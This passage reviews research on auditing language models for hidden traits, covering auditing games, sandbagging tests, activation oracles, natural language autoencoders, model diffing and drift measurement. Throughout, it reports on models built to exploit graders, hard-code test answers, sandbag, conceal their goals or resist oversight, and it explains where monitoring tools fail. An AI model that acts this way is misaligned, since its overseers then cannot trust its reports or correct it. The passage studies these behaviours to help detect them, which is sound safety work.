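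Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found the objective. Bricken and colleagues (2025) later replaced the people with AI agents, which can repeat the same audit many times. The agents could find the objective with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own training data, but failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the first autoencoder worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching for incriminating documents.

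In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with full access assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. An archive of training data is therefore most useful to an auditor who already has a good guess about what to look for. Some self-training runs may contain no document that reveals the problem, as with the ordinary coding problems that Shao and colleagues' models wrote for themselves.

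### Fifty-six models and one automated auditor

An auditing tool that works on one model may fail on models made differently. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

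The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one of 12 extra tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every target and condition, for a total of about 11,600 investigations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
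|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Text completion has the model continue a document outside the chat format. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, and the third tool has the model write the user's next message. In the automated versions, another model writes many different prompts and gives the agent all the results.

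One target model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent used the user-message tool, which makes the model write messages as a user, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

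White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On targets with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Success averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training, and no tool outperformed ordinary chat there by more than 2.1 percentage points.

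### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

Some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent still gave the wrong answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the agent sometimes didn't use a tool at all. This happened in two-thirds of the runs in which it had to write its own text-completion prompts.

Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating them. In other cases the agent had a real clue but drew the wrong conclusion. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for that trick. Anyone who plans to have agents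 monitor other agents' training should therefore test those agents and their tools together.

The scoring is also lenient. An auditor that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one is counted as successful, but a developer who didn't know the answer would have to investigate all ten. Since all 56 targets had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a normal model.

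### Sandbagging and false accusations

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game about sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The password let the researchers reliably confirm which models were sandbagging, because a model that improves when given the password must already have had the ability. To mislead the auditors, the red team also gave models odd habits that didn't affect their scores, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

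The auditors, or blue team, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes for deception. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and the ability to train the models as well, they judged two of the five correctly.

Training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But training sometimes improved a harmless model too, so an improvement didn't prove that the model had been hiding anything. A developer who only wants an accurate measure of ability can use this method without knowing which models are sandbagging. With so few models and only one blue team, the game can't provide reliable error rates, but it shows that a strange habit can easily be mistaken for evidence of concealment.

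### Activation oracles

Probes and sparse autoencoders give an auditor scores or lists of features to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study.

The question contains a placeholder for each activation. Early in the oracle's processing, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position, after scaling v to the same length:

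h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), scaling it to that length gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives (3, 9). The scaling gives activations of different sizes a comparable effect.

The oracle trained on about a million examples with known answers. During training, it answered questions about the target's hidden instructions, classified texts as true or false, or as positive or negative, and predicted the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. Training took only ten hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model.

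Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models that conceal information. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another, the models followed encoded instructions that they were trained not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

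The oracle is often wrong, and its confident answers are little more reliable than its hesitant ones. The wording of the question also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasing could change the scores of their own oracles by about 10%. An auditor must also think of the right question, which is hard when the trait is unknown.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. It consists of two language models, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialised as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study.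 It receives the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear formula turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

If h is the original activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). One description leads to a reconstruction of (0.8, 0.6), with an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and another leads to (1, 0), with an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first. At the same time, supervised training teaches the reconstructor to get closer to h from whatever the verbaliser wrote.

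Researchers measure an autoencoder's success by comparing its average error with the error from always guessing the mean activation. If these errors are 0.08 and 0.40, the autoencoder explains 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 80% of the variance. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 60–80%.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even though the reconstructions improved.

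The descriptions often contain false details. A description of a passage about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific claims, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more often right than isolated ones.

Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a large training run would be impractical. A developer would have to choose a few tokens from a few transcripts. Reusing one autoencoder for several checkpoints could save some compute, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in explained variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model.

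### An audit without the training data

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that exploits its graders, but didn't give the auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, access to the training data. They also trained the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that didn't mention the Oxford paper. The auditor found the hidden goal in 12–15% of runs with the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it.

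In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and read descriptions of the model's activations as it answered. Some of these described the behaviour as an example of known biases in reward models. The sparse autoencoder also had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing connecting this to reward models. The agent with descriptions didn't find significantly more of the individual habits, so the descriptions mainly helped by explaining habits it had already found.

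A 12% success rate is low for a single audit, but a developer can repeat the audit. If the runs were independent, ten of them would have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with at most 26% if the success rate were below 3%. The developer would still have to work out which of the ten reports was correct.

Two choices probably made the result look better than it would on an unfamiliar model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have no such guide to the right layer. The researchers also changed the grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was reasonable because the original instructions gave such evidence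 too little credit, but it could only help agents with access to the internals.

### Whether the description comes from the activation

A fluent description of a model's activations may reflect what the describing model already knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained to interpret activations answered 64% correctly, and so did an ordinary copy that saw only the original text. With a Ministral model, the copy that saw only the text did better, by 68% to 61%.

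A describer could reconstruct much of the input from the target's activations and then answer from general knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested cases where the describer had knowledge that the target lacked. It tended to answer from its own knowledge, so its answers provided no information about the target.

Karvonen and colleagues' experiments partly answer this objection. Their oracles had never trained on the models with secrets, and the secret words weren't in the input, so correct answers had to come from the activations or from lucky guesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still warns that oracles are hard to evaluate in general because they might be reconstructing the text.

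The objection applies more directly to the audit without training data. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained the story of the Oxford paper. It might have recognised a chocolate recipe and reproduced the story from those weights. The result would still be useful to an auditor, because the target's weights contain the same story, but it would be weaker evidence that the target was using the story when it wrote the recipe.

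Reconstruction is also a flawed measure of truth because a description can identify an activation without saying what is in it, much as a library barcode identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were still better at classifying those activations.

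*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on Qwen2.5-7B in which one autoencoder started with deliberately implausible summaries, such as a claim that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal autoencoder, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

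Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found better results on Claude models, whose descriptions became more informative with training on questions with known answers. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, which suggests the two models weren't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. But this check wouldn't rule out a consistent false vocabulary, because if "dogs" stood for baking, the French word for dogs could too. A stricter test uses facts that a model may infer but can't or won't state when asked. One such fact, used in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is the native language of people who wrote essays in English.

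### Models trained to explain themselves

The target could also learn to explain its own behaviour. This might help if a model has privileged access, meaning that it can learn to describe its own workings better than another model can. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by fine-tuning several models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B did best, even against a model with 70 billion parameters. They found similar advantages when models predicted the effect of changing an activation or removing part of a prompt. But the model being explained stayed frozen while its copy learned to explain it. In a continuing training run, the model's behaviour would also change, and the explanations might go out of date.

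Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied that problem. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. They recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to say whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. They used the loss

−log p(explanation) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

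The first term trains the model to produce the recorded explanations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises changes in how the model answers the questions themselves. This penalty reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them.

Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The recorded explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. During training, the model starts answering B in both cases, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would change nothing. When the old and new explanations conflicted, the model gave the one that matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, even though it had been trained on the old one. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about users' stories and 63% for refusals.

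They also found some evidence that the answers and explanations share a mechanism. When they replaced activations inside the model, changes that affected the answer usually affected the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty on changed answers, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations matched the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

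Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the training explanations were correct for the current model, and it disappeared at 60% or below. That threshold probably doesn't apply generally. In another experiment, the model trained on Llama's explanations still described itself better than it described Llama, even though those explanations agreed with Qwen's original ones in only 53% of cases. Random errors may disrupt coupling more than the consistent patterns in another model's explanations do.

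In the experiments most relevant to monitoring, the model received other training at the same time, including on real conversations, emotionally warm replies and examples of refusal. Its behaviour shifted, and its explanations changed to match without any new examples of correct explanations. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers could use these explanations to monitor changes throughout training with few resources.

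For now, self-explanation gives developers information they can already get by removing the hint and running the model again. It would be more valuable if it also worked for questions that are hard to test, but each model in these experiments learned and answered only one kind of question. The added training also gave the model no incentive to conceal anything. Training that rewarded hidden cheating might make a model's explanations stop matching its behaviour, but Guo and colleagues didn't test that.

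### What planted goals leave out

A planted trait gives the auditor an unusual advantage because someone could describe it before training began. The model that exploits its graders had even read about its own motive, so a description could use phrases such as "reward model bias". Shao and colleagues' coding models, by contrast, stopped refusing malware requests without reading anything about refusal. The AuditBench targets that learned only from examples are probably closer to these coding models, and they were harder to audit.

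A planted trait may also leave clearer traces than an unplanned one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas an unplanned trait may be more spread out. Karvonen and colleagues note that realistic training changes many things at once. An auditor would have to decide which changes matter, and a single goal might not connect them.

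Unplanned traits could be easier to find in other respects. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to fool the auditors. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a model that starts sandbagging by itself might reason about it openly, which a chain-of-thought monitor could catch. Auditors' success rate on real training runs could therefore be higher or lower than in an auditing game.

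An agent in these games also gets credit only for finding the planted trait. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the odd habits that Llama already had, so an agent could discover a real problem and still lose. Finding such problems is the purpose of auditing an ordinary training run. Without an answer key, the developer has to confirm each finding by predicting how the model will behave on new prompts and checking whether the earlier checkpoint behaves the same way.

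## Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who keeps the checkpoint from before training can compare it with the finished model. Whatever the training taught the model must lie in the difference between the two, while habits the model already had appear in both and largely cancel out. Without the earlier checkpoint, an auditor must separate a new trait from everything the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning also uses a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining, so the difference between the checkpoints should be easier to study than the whole model.

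Subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it gives billions of small numbers that nobody can interpret. Model diffing methods therefore usually run both checkpoints on the same text and compare their activations or outputs. A change that affects the model only in rare situations may not show up on the chosen text. The comparison also picks up harmless changes, which the developer has to separate from the rest. The developer must also choose the right earlier checkpoint, which is harder when agents merge several models into one, as they did in Athanor.

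### Activation differences

The simplest comparison uses text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They recorded activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For token position j, they calculated

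δⱼ = average over all texts x of [hⱼ(x, fine-tuned) − hⱼ(x, original)]

where h is the activation. Suppose there are two texts, on which the original model's activations are (0.4, 1.0) and (0.9, 0.2) and the fine-tuned model's are (0.7, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.2). The differences are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0), so δ is (0.25, 0.05). Both models read the same texts, so most of what is specific to each text cancels. What remains is a constant shift that the fine-tuned model carries whatever it reads.

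The team turned this vector into words in two ways. First, they gave the model a prompt in which it has to repeat each word, replaced the last word's activation with the vector, and looked at which word the model produced. Second, while the fine-tuned model answered everyday requests, they steered it with the vector as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, so reading its training data would not have revealed the preference. The first method produced "cat" and "kitty". With steering, the response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included a line about "cozy cat coffee".

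The full test covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one was the model with a preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained to do, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

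| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Every prompt went to both the original and the fine-tuned model, so the black-box agent could also compare their responses. Having both models evidently helps much less if the auditor can only prompt them.

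However, a grade of 2 is easy to earn. For the misaligned models, the agent could earn one by naming the topic of the training data, such as medicine, or by noticing the bad advice. Without sending any prompts, it reliably detected misaligned data or odd behaviour in only three of those six models. A developer usually knows what data a model was trained on and wants to know what else it learned.

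### Crosscoders

An average difference puts every change into one vector. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, tries to separate them. It is a sparse autoencoder that trains on two models at once. For each text it calculates one strength fⱼ for each feature j, and uses the same strengths to rebuild both models' activations:

original ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(original) + constant

fine-tuned ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(fine-tuned) + constant

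Each feature has two directions, one for each model. If a concept is new, the original model has no use for it, and its direction should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δⱼ = ½ · [1 + (‖dⱼ(fine-tuned)‖ − ‖dⱼ(original)‖) / (the larger of the two lengths)]

A feature whose length is 2.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original scores 0.975. A score near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a score above 0.9 marks it as new.

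*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many features with high scores aren't new. Training usually penalizes long directions. If a concept matters only a little in the original model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero, leaving the concept in the reconstruction error. The crosscoder can also rebuild the concept in the original model from other features, so that different features represent the same concept in the two models.

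To find these mistakes, they calculated the multiple of each supposedly new feature that best fit each model's activations, then divided the original model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. If the multiples are 0.6 for the original and 0.9 for the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 0.67, so the original already contains much of the concept. A ratio near zero would support the claim that the feature is new.

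Minder and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B and its developer's chat-trained version. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as new, but many failed the test. A crosscoder trained with a different rule, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch instead of penalising length, avoided most of these errors. It found features for false information, personal questions and several distinct reasons to refuse a request. This is encouraging for monitoring because chat training is broad, and the features separated some of its effects. But they didn't plant an unwanted trait in the chat model, so they couldn't measure how many important changes the crosscoder missed.

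Crosscoders can miss a narrow change entirely. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version designed for small differences, which found a feature with a confirmed effect on behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested. Two alternatives that used the newer training rule did so in only four. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it defines a false positive as finding no relevant feature, which most people would call a miss. The figure therefore doesn't show how many irrelevant features the method also reports.

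Training a crosscoder also takes a lot of compute. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison of two models. A developer might do this for the first and last checkpoints of an important run, but repeating it for dozens of checkpoints in between would take much more compute.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip the activations and compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. These scores, called logits, are what a model converts into probabilities. For a token v after text x, the difference is

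Δᵛ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original

Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "cake" from −2 to 1 and the logit of "the" from 8 to 8.5. The model will still write "the", so nobody reading its output would notice a change. But the method ranks "cake" first because its logit rose by 3, while the logit of "the" rose by only 0.5. The method can therefore detect changes that rarely or never appear in the model's answers.

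With the recommended settings, Diff Mining uses the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 web documents. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token made the list. For the cat-loving model, "cats" made the list at 11.7% of positions, and "kitten" and "furry" were also near the top. The method needs the model's logits but not its internals, and most companies don't show outsiders the full set of logits.

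Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with activation differences, using the same agent and grading for both. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and the agent did better with them, whether the training data contained only documents about the planted facts or also included twice as much ordinary web text. But the comparison covered only one model, Qwen3 1.7B, and one set of false facts, about baking cakes. They also decoded the activation differences with a simpler method that Minder, Slocum and colleagues had found weaker than the word-repeating prompt. Diff Mining may still be better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

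They also applied Diff Mining to a Llama version of the model that exploits its graders. On ordinary web text, the top tokens related to at least a third of the model's 52 planted beliefs about reward models. "AI" ranked first, "Kotlin" (a programming language) fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The top tokens changed with the type of text. On multilingual text they included names of colours, which matched a planted belief that reward models like Spanish answers to mention a colour, and on maths problems they included "odds".

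These matches are easier to see when you already know the hidden goal. The same list also contained "for", "in" and "to", and an auditor who read "aluminum" and "iron" would still have to guess that the model adds atomic numbers to its answers. Kocher and colleagues didn't test whether an agent could infer the hidden goal from the tokens. They recommend the method as a first pass, which seems right because it takes little work.

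A second version sorts the tokens into groups. It puts the logit increases into a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximates M as the product of two smaller tables, M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. When a model had learned false facts about both baking and code comments, one group was mostly about baking and another mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. A developer would want to discard that group, but separating it from the others is useful.

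Diff Mining ranks tokens by how much they changed, not by how much they matter. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the training data, pornographic tokens often rose. They suggest that earlier training had suppressed such words and that the web text brought them back. Someone looking for a hidden goal could waste time on this change, but a developer might want to know about it.

### Describing the difference in words

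An auditor who is given a list of tokens still has to work out what they have in common. The verbaliser of a natural language autoencoder normally writes a description of a single activation. If it were given the difference between two models' activations instead, it might do some of this interpretation for the auditor. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test of this idea with verbalisers that had never been trained on differences.

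The researchers first checked whether a verbaliser responds sensibly to arithmetic on activations, using word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the best position, its descriptions mentioned the expected word 80–87% of the time and almost never the subtracted one.

They then applied the verbalisers to models trained to hide a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. The descriptions named the secret word for most of them. The best positions were often in the standing instructions and formatting before the user's message, so the auditor didn't have to think of a revealing question or have the model write anything. Some of the words named were false leads. For example, the descriptions mentioned "book" for nearly all the models, including those with other secrets, so a mention of "book" is poor evidence that it is the secret word.

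The verbaliser did worse with misalignment. The researchers gave an agent the results from each method for three Qwen models trained on bad advice and graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Method | Mean grade |
|---|---|
| Activation differences | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Questions to both models | 1.80 |

The descriptions usually began with the format of the text, for example "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". The agent took these labels as the main finding and seldom went on to identify the misaligned behaviour. All three white-box methods scored well above the black-box agent, but their ranking could easily change because the comparison covered only three models.

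Additional training helped somewhat. The researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-7B's verbaliser for naming secret words from differences, then tested it on models that weren't used in its training. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

A verbaliser that works after light fine-tuning can fail after heavier training. The verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens. Before reusing a verbaliser, a developer can check how far the activations have moved by dividing their average squared change by their normal variation between texts. A ratio of 0 means no change, and 1 means that training moved the activations about as far as ordinary texts differ from each other. The ratio is only a rough guide, because some models' verbalisers worked better than others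 after large shifts.

### The misaligned-persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's activations before and after training on bad data. The comparison revealed a change in the model's character as well as the topic of the training data. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active, then tested them by steering. Several corresponded to misaligned personas. The most influential, a "toxic persona" feature, could make the original model misbehave, and its activity helped predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make it behave well again.

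This approach suits a developer because the same autoencoder works for both checkpoints, at least while the model hasn't changed too much, and rechecking a known feature takes little compute. It relies on the original model already having a feature for the trait. That is often a fair assumption, since earlier research cited by Minder, Slocum and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing abilities. But a persona feature would reveal only one kind of problem. Nobody has shown that the coding models that stopped refusing malware requests in Shao and colleagues' experiments had taken on a toxic persona, and they may have just become more willing to complete any coding task.

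### Why narrow training is easy to detect

Most of these successes involve models trained on thousands of examples about one topic. Minder, Slocum and colleagues argue that this makes the models unrealistically easy to diagnose. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by treating everything it reads as slightly related to baking. The average difference picks up this constant bias.

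They tested this explanation by removing the bias. Let P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖² be the matrix that keeps only the part of an activation that lies along δ. They replaced that part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the original model's:

h′ = P · h(original) + (I − P) · h(fine-tuned)

where I leaves an activation unchanged. If δ is (1, 0), for example, h′ takes its first number from the original model and its second from the fine-tuned one. After this change, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them, Qwen and Llama, got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the bias were a form of overfitting. The result for Gemma on web text was unclear, because almost any replacement disrupted that model.

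The researchers added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 documents containing false facts, and even the smallest addition made the trace much weaker. With equal numbers of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. With twice as many web documents as false ones, the steered model's output revealed little more than an unsteered model's.

A model can keep most of what it learned while the traces in its average activations fade. Llama 3.2 1B absorbed the false facts less well when the data was mixed, which partly explains why its traces faded. But the traces also faded in Qwen and Gemma, where learning dropped much less.

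The objection is weaker against Diff Mining, which still worked on the mixed data, and against crosscoders, which produced readable features for broad chat training. It is strongest against the average difference, which showed little or no trace when Minder, Slocum and colleagues applied it to chat training. Results were in between for models trained on images and text from a particular field.

### Broad reinforcement learning and long runs

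Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task would probably leave weaker and more scattered traces than the planted facts did. The team editing the data can't fix this by narrowing it, since variety is often the purpose of the training. So if the average difference shows nothing after such a run, that is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

If a self-training loop sets only coding problems, code-related changes that the developer already knows about may dominate the difference between checkpoints. They could hide a smaller change, such as the loss of refusals. In a related experiment, Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on false facts with the base models from before chat training. The difference included everything the models had learned from chat training, yet the agents identified the false facts about as well as when it didn't. The narrow fine-tuning, which came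 last, had obscured the effects of the broader chat training. Training on code could likewise obscure any side effects, though nobody has tested this.

Methods that separate changes from each other, such as crosscoders and grouped tokens, should work better in either situation. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints might also help if a side effect began at a different time from the main improvement.

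None of these comparisons tracked a model through long reinforcement learning or repeated rounds of self-training. The planted traits came mainly from supervised fine-tuning, and most studies compared models only before and after training. Vo and colleagues came closest to repeated training with ten generations of models with a preference for owls, but their experiment tracked a known trait through fresh copies of one model. It doesn't show whether diffing would reveal an unknown change that accumulates over many updates.

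### Measuring drift in behaviour

Developers can also ask both checkpoints the same questions and compare the answers. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a small change in the score may be chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure this variation and the smallest real change such a test can detect.

Kaplan used three sets of questions. The first tested whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required, and the second tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets contained 30 questions in six wordings. The third contained 35 harmful requests. A separate model labeled each answer as aligned or not. Turning down the extra resources, for example, counted as aligned. Drift was the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

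Every model answered every question twice. Nothing changed between the two rounds, so any difference was noise. Across 40 versions of the models, the two scores for self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A statistical test gave a false positive in two of the 40 cases, which matches its intended error rate of 5%. When the judge scored the same answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding more questions would therefore improve the test more than using a better judge.

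The smallest drift that the test can reliably detect follows from the standard error (SE) of the comparison:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

With a standard error of 1.14 points, a test that limits false alarms to 5% has an 80% chance of finding a real change of 3.2 points, which is the minimum detectable change. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so halving this minimum takes four times as many questions.

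The smallest detectable change in self-interest was about 3 points when Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, because there were only 35 questions. A developer worried about refusals would need many more questions.

Kaplan then created drift of different strengths by training each model on the same 6,000 medical questions and varying only the share of subtly harmful answers, from none to all. The table shows how much Qwen's self-interest changed compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. The last row shows how far activations moved along a direction for power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift in the version trained only on harmful answers.

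| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift without reasoning (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the smallest change in this series that could be distinguished from noise was an 8.7-point drop in the model trained on 90% harmful answers. The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged, but the same weights scored 30 points lower when Kaplan turned reasoning off. At 75%, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to remove about four-fifths of the drift. The model didn't seem to be hiding bad intentions, since it rarely followed misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

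One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model while it reasons, so the drift might show up in a different place. Until someone tests that, it makes sense to run the questions both with and without reasoning.

The overall score alone would not have revealed the problem. In a preliminary test covering seven kinds of behaviour, Qwen's overall score fell by only 2.6 points after fully harmful training, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But its score for self-interest worsened by about 18 points and its score for acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second change was borderline. If the seven groups were equal in size, two such falls would lower the average by about 5 points, which is still hard to distinguish from noise when the interval is that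 wide. Groups chosen for their large changes partly reflect luck, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment. In that experiment, the self-interest score fell by less, 12 points.

The internal readings showed the change earlier, but they also shifted after harmless training. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from adding harmful content. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds could also differ by about 20% of the full shift. A developer who saw this reading rise between two checkpoints could not tell from that alone whether the model had become more power-seeking.

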